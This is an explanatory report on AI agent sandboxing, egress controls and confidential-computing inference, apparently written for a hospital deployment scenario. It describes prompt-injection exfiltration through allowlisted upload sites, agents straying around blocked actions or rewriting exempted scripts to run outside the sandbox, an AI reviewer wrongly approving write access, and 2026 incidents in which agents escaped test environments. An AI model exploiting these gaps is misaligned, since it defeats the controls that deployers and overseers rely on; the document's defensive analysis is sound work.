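Claude Code's sandbox has two modes with the same file and network limits. In *auto-allow* mode, most commands inside the sandbox run without approval, while in *regular permissions* mode they go through the usual approval process. Codex separates the two questions completely. One setting fixes what commands can reach, and another determines when Codex has to ask. OpenAI describes three levels for the first setting:

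- `read-only` lets Codex inspect files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`, the default for local work, lets it edit files in the project and run routine commands there.
- `danger-full-access` removes the file and network limits.

The newer OpenAI's *Permissions* calls these levels permission profiles and shortens the name of the second to `:workspace`.

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and it splits each job into two phases. The setup phase, which can install software, has access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI's system removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so an injected instruction that the agent reads while working can't reach them. The agent also has no internet access in this second phase unless the user has enabled it.

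Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to stop. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also rerun it outside, usually with approval. An administrator can prevent both behaviors. One simple test in Anthropic's documentation is to ask the agent to create a file in the home directory. If the file appears and nobody has permitted writes there, the sandbox isn't working.

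### NVIDIA's OpenShell

NVIDIA's open-source *OpenShell* enforces policy further from the agent. It runs agents in sandboxes, and a *supervisor* checks each outgoing request against the deployer's policy. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, file and process rules are fixed once a sandbox starts, but the deployer can change network rules and credentials during the run.

The developer guide of June 2026 put the supervisor inside each sandbox, where it started the agent as a restricted process. By October, NVIDIA described a design that kept both enforcement and real credentials outside the agent's workload. The location matters because an attacker who takes over the agent's kernel also controls any supervisor running on it. One product built on the design gives each run its own microVM and keeps the supervisor, the decision service and the credentials outside it, according to Help Net Security's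 *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments*. A program that controls the whole microVM would therefore find no key in it.

The OpenShell Reference Architecture adds a second enforcement point in hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes one group of machines for the models, another for the agents and their tools, and a separate processor, BlueField-4, for security software. This software, called Sentry, is unrelated to gVisor's kernel of the same name. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that one of NVIDIA's system designs puts BlueField-4 on the path between the agent and its model. An agent needs the model for every new decision, so cutting this connection would stop it from planning further steps. NVIDIA claims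 that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds, but the agent can send out a small file in less time.

The products differ most in their starting limits and in how those limits can widen:

| System | Where commands can write | Network at the start | How access widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox on | project, temporary and added directories | no permitted hosts | a person or model approves, or a setting permits it |
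| Codex on a user's computer | project and temporary directories | off | a person or model approves, or a setting permits it |
| Codex in the cloud | its own container | on for setup, then off | the user enables internet access |
| OpenShell | paths the policy lists as writable | only destinations in the policy | the deployer changes the policy |

### Allowed sites that accept uploads

Many sites that agents need for downloads also accept uploads. A coding agent may need GitHub to fetch software, but anyone with a GitHub account can store files there. Anthropic names github.com as a domain through which data can leak. If the rule covers only the hostname, an injected instruction can make the agent upload the ward notes to an attacker's project on the same site, and the proxy will allow it because the hostname is on the list.

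A finer rule depends on the operation. For some kinds of traffic, OpenShell's supervisor can allow reads through a service and block writes through it. NVIDIA says its policy engine checks which program is making the request, the destination, the method and the path. The hospital could let its agents download from one GitHub project and block every upload. Small amounts of data can still leak, because the agent chooses the address it requests. An address can contain a patient's name, and the server that receives it may keep a record.

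Another option is to avoid the live site. By default, Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent gets stored results instead of contacting the pages. This also reduces its exposure to injected text, although a stored page can contain an injection too.

Agents that operate a browser are harder to control, because they act through clicks and keystrokes. A click at one point on the screen might open a menu or place an order, and a sandbox can't tell which from the coordinates alone. *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox for browser agents, therefore enforces its rules on HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website's server. The agent has to send a request to the server to change anything in the user's account, so one rule can cover a button, a keyboard shortcut and a script that all trigger the same purchase.

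ceLLMate creates a policy for the user's task and applies it to a browser session reserved for the agent. If the hospital wants an agent to compare medicine prices, the policy could permit requests that load product pages and refuse the request that submits an order. The agent itself needs no changes. But somebody has to work out which requests correspond to which actions on each site, and a redesign of the site can make the rules out of date. Checking clicks would require similar work for every page layout, which is likely to change more often than the requests behind it.

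### Tools outside the sandbox

A sandbox may cover only part of an agent. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If the hospital blocks shell commands from reading the ward notes, the file-reading tool can still open the notes unless a second rule forbids it.

The gap is wider for *tool servers*, programs that offer an agent extra functions, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Code starts local tool servers with the user's full access. Suppose Dr Weber installs one that searches documents on her computer. The kernel blocks a shell command that tries to open a ward note, but the agent can get the same text through the tool server because the sandbox rules don't apply to that server.

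Putting the entire agent and its tool servers in a container or virtual machine places them all inside one boundary. A tool may still belong outside if its purpose is to protect something from the agent. The Git proxy holds a real token, so it has to be out of the agent's reach. It is safe outside the boundary because it accepts only a few operations and checks each one, whereas a general document search with Dr Weber's full access does neither.

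### Project files that act too early

A coding project can contain settings and scripts for the agent that opens it, so a stranger who wrote the project may also have written part of the agent's policy. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a new project. Rashidi's review describes two flaws that could be exploited before the user answered. CVE-2025-59536 allowed Claude Code to run a project's code, and CVE-2026-21852 allowed a malicious project to extract data, including the user's Anthropic keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, respectively.

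In both cases the user's decision came too late. Opening the project inside a container would still have limited what the project's code could reach, but any keys in the container would have remained exposed.

Claude Code now ignores some settings when they come from a project. For example, a project cannot turn off the sandbox's file rules or authorise the proxy to release a hidden key. A project can still list commands to run outside the sandbox, unless an administrator or the user has locked that setting. Those commands go through the normal approval process.

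Attackers have good reason to keep looking for flaws of this kind. Rashidi reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required an attack through ordinary use, such as opening a project or web page that the contestant controlled. Merely persuading the model to produce forbidden text didn't count.

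### Allowlists, denylists and human approval

A *denylist* names what an agent must not do and permits everything else. A harmful action missing from the list therefore succeeds, perhaps without anyone noticing. Omissions from an allowlist are easier to catch because they block harmless actions, and somebody complains. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a study that found 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 published command denylists fragile, depending on the class of bypass tested. A list of forbidden websites has a similar weakness, since an attacker can always register a new site.

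Denylists are still useful for making exceptions to a broader permission. Internally, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex contact expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It blocks pastebin.com, for example, where people can post text for others to read. In Codex's network rules, a prohibition always overrides a permission.

Human approval can handle cases that the policy's author did not foresee, but people tire of it and click "approve" without paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic did not report whether users judged the remaining prompts more carefully, so the figure is evidence of saved time and only indirect evidence of better security.

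*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system called YoloFS, based on a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. According to Rashidi, its developers found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and interrupting its work with constant approval requests. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts or rejects them, and it also saves snapshots. It asks the user for access rules as the agent comes across new files, so nobody has to write the full policy in advance.

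In an example from the paper, an agent builds a program that includes a malicious package. The build runs without a permission prompt, and the agent notices the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different package. This lets the user judge a list of actual changes, which is easier than judging a command with unknown effects. A rollback can't recall data that has left the machine, so confidential files still need a rule that applies before the agent opens them.

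A second model can take over some approvals. Codex offers a reviewer that lets low-risk requests proceed and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. But the reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, so if the policy permits uploads to a site, an upload of ward notes to that site goes ahead without review.

NVIDIA tested a similar arrangement by having agents try to get write access to a protected GitHub project in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, the AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. Even one error in 416 decisions is a risk, because an attacker who can keep submitting proposals needs only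 one success. The result supports placing a fixed check behind the reviewer, though it comes from NVIDIA's own test of a single target.

### Mistakes in the policy

All these mechanisms enforce a written policy, which can contain mistakes. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author and that none deals with errors in the policy. NVIDIA has since added a *policy prover* to OpenShell, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. If they don't, it gives an example of an action that the policy permits but the limits forbid. The hospital could set the limit "no agent may write to the records server" and check each new policy against it, but the prover can't check whether that limit is the right one.

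In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission, through flaws or misconfiguration in the environments that were supposed to contain them. These were test and training environments, where agents were sometimes asked to carry out attacks, so the incidents don't give a failure rate for ordinary products. But they show that specialists with strong reasons to contain an agent can get the set-up wrong. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and after a further incident said it would resume work with its most capable models only with additional safeguards. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

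### Working without a network

Turning off the network removes the most direct way for data to leave, but also much of what makes an agent useful. An offline agent can't look up current documentation, query a remote database or download a package. Codex's setup phase partly solves this by letting the user install known dependencies in advance. But an agent that discovers a missing library halfway through a task has to manage without it or wait for somebody to change the settings.

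An allowlist can also stop legitimate programs from working. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs that don't support the proxy can't connect even to a permitted host, including most database drivers and the remote-login program `ssh`. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox. None of the three makers has published a figure for how many tasks fail for these reasons, so a deployer has to measure it by running its own typical tasks with and without the restrictions.

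Users often respond to these failures by making exceptions. Claude Code lets them exempt a command from the sandbox, and the command then runs with the user's full file and network access. If the exemption covers a script in the project directory, the agent can rewrite the script and run its own code outside the sandbox. Adding only the missing directory or host to the policy is safer when that is enough. NVIDIA also warns that agents can stray from their task when an action is blocked or a tool is missing. For example, an agent that can't install a statistics package might try to send the data to an online calculator, which the egress rule would also have to block.

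## How confidential computing hides data from the cloud operator

Ordinary encryption protects the hospital's notes on a disk and while they cross a network, but not while a model works on them. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompt is then in memory as *plaintext*, i.e. unencrypted. The host's operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it there.

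The server must decrypt the prompt before prefill. A model does arithmetic on numbers that represent the text, and ordinary encryption turns these into apparently random numbers, so the same arithmetic would give a meaningless answer. Once the prompt is decrypted, the cloud operator's *hypervisor*, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual machines, can read the prompt, the key-value cache, the answer and the weights.

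A contract can forbid the operator from reading customers' data, but the operator would still be able to, and a court can order a company to hand over whatever it can read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives the example of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Those chats were stored, so a rule against keeping them would also have helped, but it wouldn't stop an administrator from reading data in memory during the computation.

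*Confidential computing* closes most of this gap by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Protecting a program from its host

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, define a TEE by three properties:

- *Confidentiality*: the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold.
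- *Integrity*: the hardware detects tampering, for example when the host puts an old copy of some memory back in place of the current one.
- *Attestation*: the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded.

A sandbox protects the host from the program, while a TEE protects the program and its data from the host. If Dr Weber's plotting program runs in an ordinary microVM, it can't read the host's files, but the host can read all of the program's memory. A confidential virtual machine also prevents the host from reading that memory.

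A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides data from the cloud operator but doesn't limit what the program inside it does, so a hospital that wants both kinds of protection can run a sandbox such as gVisor inside a confidential virtual machine.

The operator also keeps control over whether the program runs, and can switch off the machine or give the program no processor time. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) excludes such attacks from its security goals because anyone who runs the infrastructure can carry them out trivially.

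### From single processes to whole machines with GPUs

Intel's SGX protects part of a single process, called an *enclave*. The operating system still starts the process and gives it memory, but it can't read what is in the enclave. This keeps the trusted computing base small, so a flaw in the operating system's kernel doesn't directly expose the data. However, SGX is hard to develop for and supports less software. According to Schambach and colleagues, these problems and its slowness have held back its adoption. Still, *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a 2026 system by Steiakakis and Vasiliadis that runs Python-based language model inference inside SGX enclaves.

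Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its guest kernel. The hospital can run unmodified programs in such a *confidential virtual machine*, which is much of its appeal. But the trusted computing base now includes the guest kernel and every privileged program in the machine, as well as the processor and its firmware. A bug in any of these can expose the notes.

Neither design is enough for a large model, because the computation takes place on GPUs. NVIDIA's *confidential computing mode* extends the protected area to them. The GPU starts in a special state and agrees with the confidential virtual machine on a secret key for the traffic between them. The mode also disables tracing tools that could leak protected memory and restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, since precise timing can reveal something about the data.

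The protection differs from place to place along the data's route:

| Where the data is | What protects it |
|---|---|
| CPU memory | encryption by the processor |
| PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU | encryption of every copied block |
| The channel that carries commands to the GPU | encryption |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs, on Blackwell | encryption |
| GPU memory | a hardware barrier against access from outside |

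The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so data copied over PCIe passes through a *bounce buffer*, a piece of memory that the host can also read. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts each block of data before putting it in the buffer, so the host can read only encrypted data there. The GPU then fetches the block and decrypts it. The cipher, AES-GCM, also lets the receiver detect any change to a block.

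Descriptions of how GPU memory is protected are often imprecise. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the links and the command channel. Schambach and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 GPUs secure their memory through isolation at the PCIe link. This suggests that data is readable within the GPU's memory and that the hardware blocks outside requests for it. A deployer should assume this unless NVIDIA documents memory encryption for the specific GPU.

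The distinction does not matter against an administrator who attacks with software, because the GPU blocks the request either way. It matters more against someone who opens the machine and attaches probes, although the memory of these GPUs is harder to tap than ordinary memory modules because it sits in the same package as the processor.

### One question, step by step

Dr Weber asks which antibiotics a patient has had. A program on the hospital's own network, the *client*, finds the relevant notes and puts them into a prompt. Before sending the prompt to the rented machine, the client must verify that the machine is a genuine TEE and runs the expected software.

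**The machine measures its software.** A *measurement* is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the first piece of software, the firmware. Each stage then measures the next one before starting it and adds the result to a protected register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If the operator has replaced the kernel, the final value will be wrong, and no later program can correct it.

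**The CPU signs a report.** The client sends a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before. Software in the virtual machine creates a public and private key pair and requests a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the public key. On TDX, a protected Intel module on the host produces the report, and a separate enclave signs it. The signed report is called a *quote*, and a chain of certificates links its signature to Intel.

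The nonce stops the operator from presenting an old quote. The hash of the public key stops the operator from sending its own public key with a genuine quote from a protected machine. Without the hash, the client could be tricked into encrypting the notes with the operator's key, and the operator could then read them.

The GPU also produces a signed report when a program inside the virtual machine sends it another nonce. It signs the report with a key that it creates at start-up and certifies with a second key built into the device. The program checks that NVIDIA issued the certificates and hasn't revoked them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements in the report. The client can check the GPU's report directly, or it can rely on the program's result because the CPU has also measured that program.

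**The client compares the quote's measurements with a list of those it accepts.** The list usually comes from the publisher of the serving software. If the measurements aren't on it, the client stops before any patient data leaves the hospital. *Private Inference*, a product page from Phala, which sells such a service, says the customer's software checks the quote locally before it sends anything, so it doesn't need Phala to vouch for Phala's own machines.

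**The prompt and the answer are encrypted in transit.** The client and the virtual machine use the attested public key to agree on a session key, and the client encrypts the prompt with it. In many data centres, the encrypted connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests, where the notes would be in plaintext. In Phala's design, it ends inside the confidential virtual machine, where the serving software decrypts the prompt, sends it through the bounce buffer to the GPU and receives the output tokens the same way. The software encrypts the answer before it leaves the virtual machine, and only the client can decrypt it.

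Attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is trustworthy. A server that logs every prompt can still have a valid measurement. To connect a measurement with the software's behaviour, somebody has to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash. This requires a *reproducible build*, a build process that always produces identical output from the same source. Without this check, the client knows only that the machine runs the version its publisher named.

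Each update changes the measurement, so the client has to decide again whether to accept the new value. If the hospital automatically accepts whatever values the provider sends, the provider can add a logging function in a later update and attestation will still succeed. A public log that nobody can secretly edit stops the provider from giving one customer a special version without leaving a trace, though it doesn't prove that a version is harmless.

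### Releasing the key to the weights

The same mechanism can protect a model provider that wants to offer its model on machines it doesn't own, either at a cloud company or in the hospital's server room. Without this protection, whoever administers those machines can copy the weights, which may be worth far more than the hospital's fees.

The provider encrypts the weights file and keeps the key in a *key service*. Anyone can store or copy the encrypted file. When a confidential virtual machine starts, it sends its attestation reports to the key service, which checks them against the provider's policy. If the hardware is genuine and the software is the approved version, the service sends the key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them onto the GPU over the encrypted link. If an administrator starts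 the same virtual machine with a modified kernel, its measurement changes and the service does not send the key.

Schambach and colleagues built a system of this kind in which the key service runs in a TEE, so users can attest it before they entrust it with keys. The service releases keys in two stages. It first checks the virtual machine and its GPUs, then gives a signing key to a module in the guest kernel. The module measures the running AI program and signs the result. The program receives its secrets only if this second measurement also complies with the policy.

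Schambach and colleagues added the second stage because ordinary confidential virtual machines have a weakness. Many deployers manage their programs with Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can use `kubectl exec` to open a session inside a running container, even one in a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the session runs inside the protected area. In the new design, only the measured program receives the keys, so the administrator's session doesn't get them. The design also switches off the guest kernel's memory-dump functions to keep the administrator from copying the program's memory.

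Key release for the weights and attestation for the prompts let the hospital and the provider work together without showing each other this data. But the serving software handles both the weights and the prompts in plaintext, so both parties have to trust it. The hospital will want to read the software's source code, which the provider may consider a trade secret.

One solution is to publish the software and keep only the weights secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the community around Tinfoil, an open project for private inference. The work aims to process highly sensitive data with proprietary models while developing everything from the application layer to the infrastructure in the open. Another solution is to have an auditor examine the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the approved measurement, but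 then the hospital has to trust the auditor.

### What the deployed services let outsiders check

Apple, Google and Meta all run confidential inference for consumers. The user's phone is the client in their systems, and relays run by other companies hide its network address. Without the relays, an operator could recognise one person's requests and direct them to a machine it had tampered with.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* uses servers with Apple's own processors to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software images that these servers run and records their measurements in a public log. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. Researchers can therefore inspect the software that processes users' requests, though Apple still designs the hardware, signs the software and operates the service.

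Google promises something similar for its Gemini models with *Private AI Compute*, but outsiders have less to examine. *OpenPcc* criticises it as hard to verify because the implementation is closed-source and Google provides no compiled version for inspection. Meta's *Private Processing* serves AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, and Meta promises that neither it nor WhatsApp can read those messages. In Meta's design, the phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party.

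The AI company Cohere added confidential computing to *Model Vault*, its product for businesses, on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets a separate deployment that combines a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, told Kerner that neither Cohere, the cloud provider nor the cluster operator can see customer data. Intel's attestation service holds the approved measurements and can confirm at start-up that the virtual machine matches them.

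Govindassamy also said that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. If the report arrives with the answer, an untrusted machine could already have received the prompt, so a hospital should ask Cohere whether its software can refuse to send a prompt until a check has succeeded. Cohere plans to release its full serving software as open source so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. It hadn't done so at launch, so customers could check that the approved software was running but couldn't read all of its code.

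OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of *Private Inference* with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers are meant to stay encrypted during processing in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. OpenAI lists the service as an alpha and has given no date for general release.

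Outsiders can't yet judge the design. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how the service works, who is testing it or what it will cost. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, confirms that the team is building on trusted execution environments and end-to-end encryption, and plans private inference for ChatGPT as well as for businesses.

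Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, announced in September 2026, keeps stored data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). This determines who holds the data after a request, but doesn't by itself hide a prompt from the machine processing it. Anthropic has also published a white paper on confidential inference, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy.

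### Private from whom?

All these products use the word "private", but it has a different meaning for each party at the hospital.

The claim is strongest for the **cloud operator**. If the client checks the attestation and the hardware works as designed, the operator's administrators can't read the prompt, the answer or the cache in the protected memory. This protection covers only data that stays in that memory. If the serving software moves the cache to other machines or to disk, it has to encrypt the cache first, since Luo and colleagues could rebuild prompts from unencrypted caches. The document store also needs protection, because if the hospital searches its notes on an ordinary rented server, the operator can read them there even if the model's machine is protected.

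Whether the data is private from the **model provider** depends on the software running in the protected area, which the provider usually wrote. The hardware would protect that software even if it sent prompts back to the provider. The hospital therefore needs code that it or an auditor can inspect, and a policy that accepts only the inspected version. It should also ask what data leaves the protected area by design, such as the results of abuse checks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that under its system for these checks, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

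The **deployer** can usually read the data. In the hospital's set-up, the client is a program on the hospital's network that handles Dr Weber's question in plaintext before encrypting it, so the hospital's IT staff could log every question its doctors ask. Apple's phones avoid this because the client runs on the user's own device. The hospital could also put the client on each doctor's computer, but an IT department that manages those computers can still change the software on them.

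Confidential computing does not protect data from **other users**. A clerk has her own encrypted connection, which delivers whatever the document filter lets through. A TEE does not prevent the timing attack between users who share a cache, either.

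## What confidential computing does not protect

The claim that a cloud operator learns nothing about the hospital's questions depends on four premises:

1. The processor's secret keys stay secret.
2. The attested software does what its publisher claims.
3. The client checks the attestation before it sends anything, and stops if the check fails.
4. An observer learns nothing useful from the encrypted traffic.

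If all four are true, the operator knows when the hospital used the machine but not what Dr Weber asked. In practice, each is true only under certain conditions, and in autumn 2025 researchers extracted the secret keys with cheap equipment.

### Attacks on the memory modules

The published attacks Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all need an *interposer*, a device that sits between the processor and its memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

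| Attack | Equipment cost | Affected products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | about $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | theft of SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | theft of keys, including attestation keys |

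Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the WireTap group extended its attack to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. A client that rejects outdated firmware would therefore have accepted those machines.

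A stolen attestation key can do more damage than stolen data, because its holder can sign false reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX quote that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements. An attacker can extract a key from their own server, without touching the one the hospital rents, and use it to forge a quote that lists the approved software and contains a hash of the attacker's public key. If the attacker can also redirect the hospital's connection, as a cloud operator can, the client will encrypt the patient notes so that the attacker can read them. A key service that relies on the same kind of quote could release the decryption key for a model's weights.

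The client relies on the processor's quote to know that the program checking the NVIDIA GPU is genuine, so a forged quote also undermines the GPU check. TEE.fail ran GPU programs that passed attestation without any TEE protection, though it did not read the GPUs' memory.

Battering RAM and TEE.fail share a major root cause, as Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains. Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

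ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Adding an input that changes with every write would remove the repetition, but the processor would have to track that input for all of its protected memory. Intel's older SGX for consumer processors worked this way and resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The encryption engine is built into the processor, so a software update can't fix the problem, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

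### When the adversary owns the data centre

Intel, AMD and Arm all responded to these findings by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel added that its type of memory encryption was never meant to withstand an interposer. AMD plans no firmware update. According to Red Hot Cyber, the researchers thought Arm's CCA design might also be vulnerable, and Arm told them that its guarantees don't cover physical access.

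This reply fits a narrow reading of what the companies sell. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the usual assurance as protection that holds even when the operating system's kernel is completely compromised. A compromised kernel is a software attack, and none of the three results shows that software alone can read the notes. Chip makers do treat flaws that software can exploit as their problem. In February 2025, for example, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their internal code, and AMD released a fix.

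The reply is good enough for the hospital against an intruder on the network or an administrator who has only a login. It's weaker against a technician with a key to the server room, where locks, cameras and colleagues provide the protection. It fails against a cloud company that wants to read the notes, because the company decides who may open its machines. Red Hot Cyber's list of possible attackers includes cloud employees, people in the supply chain and law enforcement officers with access to the equipment. The Battering RAM researchers argue that hardware memory encryption was introduced to stop such people.

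When a provider says that "not even the cloud operator" can read a prompt, the hospital should take this to mean that the operator can't read it without tampering with hardware. This protection is still useful, because someone has to install a device in a particular server before the prompts arrive, whereas an administrator of an unprotected machine can copy its memory remotely.

Most of the countermeasures proposed since then try to establish where a machine is. Flashbots, whose software the TEE.fail team attacked on a laboratory test machine, replied that its production system lets operators run only in vetted cloud environments. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets a client check this kind of condition. The organisation running a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique chip number, and during attestation the client compares that number with the one in the processor's own evidence. A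 key stolen from a server elsewhere fails the comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in a similar way for Intel processors, and AMD offers registered cloud companies a signing key that identifies them.

All these schemes assume that the organisation named in the certificate is honest and guards its machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to those machines. The certificate helps a great deal if the hospital is worried that an unknown party will impersonate the cloud operator, but if it distrusts the operator itself, the certificate only confirms that the operator has the machine. These schemes therefore return the operator to the trusted computing base, even though users adopted TEEs to remove it. Avoiding trust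 in the hardware altogether requires a different technique, such as fully homomorphic encryption, which Andreoletti and colleagues regard as the long-term goal.

### Knowing which program runs

Even with a reproducible build, attestation only identifies the source code that is running. Somebody still has to read that code and judge it correctly. A public log gives everyone the same list of versions, so many people can review the code.

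A *transparency log* is a list that its keeper can only add to. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, summarises the whole list. The server can prove that a measurement is in a log of n entries by sending about log₂ n hashes, which is about 20 for a million entries. The client recomputes the root from these hashes and refuses to connect if it doesn't match the published root. A provider that wants to run a spying version for one hospital must therefore either list that version where researchers can find it or persuade the log's keeper to show the hospital a different root. Independent observers can detect a different root by comparing the roots they receive.

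But a log entry is only a hash, so if the provider hasn't published the source code, researchers can tell little more than that a new version exists. Even with the source, they may not find a problem until months after the version started processing prompts. Reviewers also miss bugs. An ordinary bug that copies part of a prompt into an error message can expose a diagnosis, and it is harder to spot than a function written to log every prompt.

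Configuration and the model need particular attention. If a program reads a setting after the hardware has measured the program, a server that keeps prompts can have the same measurement as one that doesn't, so the measurement has to cover the settings too. A hash can confirm which weights file the server loaded, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in that file and establish how the model will behave in every case.

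Cryptography doesn't settle the conflict between updating software quickly and reviewing it before use. Suppose the provider discovers a serious flaw and wants to replace the software within an hour, but a hospital's auditor needs a week to review the new version. The hospital can keep using the flawed version, shut down the assistant or accept code that nobody outside the provider has read. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, counts software updates and incidents among the unsolved challenges of these designs.

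### Whether the client really checks

A valid attestation report offers no protection if the client never checks it. This failure is easy to overlook because the system still returns answers. The hospital can test for it by pointing the client at a server with an unapproved measurement. If Dr Weber still gets an answer, the client isn't enforcing the check.

Attestation also depends on who supplies the code that verifies it. If doctors use the assistant through a web page, the provider's server sends the page and any verification code each time they open it. A dishonest provider could send one doctor a page that skips the check. An application that the hospital installs and updates itself avoids this problem.

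The check also has to apply to the connection that carries the prompt. If the client verifies one machine but sends the notes over a connection that ends at another, the verification does not protect them. Sakurai mentions known attacks of this kind on encrypted connections that use attestation. These attacks are a good reason to check again whenever the client opens a new connection, not only when the server starts.

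### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length. Chat services usually *stream* an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. The common ciphers add a fixed number of bytes to every message:

size on the network = length of the text + a constant

Anyone who can watch the connection therefore gets a list of sizes and the time gaps between them. That includes the cloud operator, the hospital's internet provider and someone on the same wireless network.

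In November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft published *Whisper Leak*, which tests whether the sizes and timing of a language model's encrypted replies reveal a conversation's topic. They prepared 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and added 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent the questions to 28 language models, recorded only the sizes and timing of the replies, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from this data.

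For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated performance in a harder case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. For many models, they report 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, which means an eavesdropper would miss most of the relevant conversations, but every flagged conversation would be relevant.

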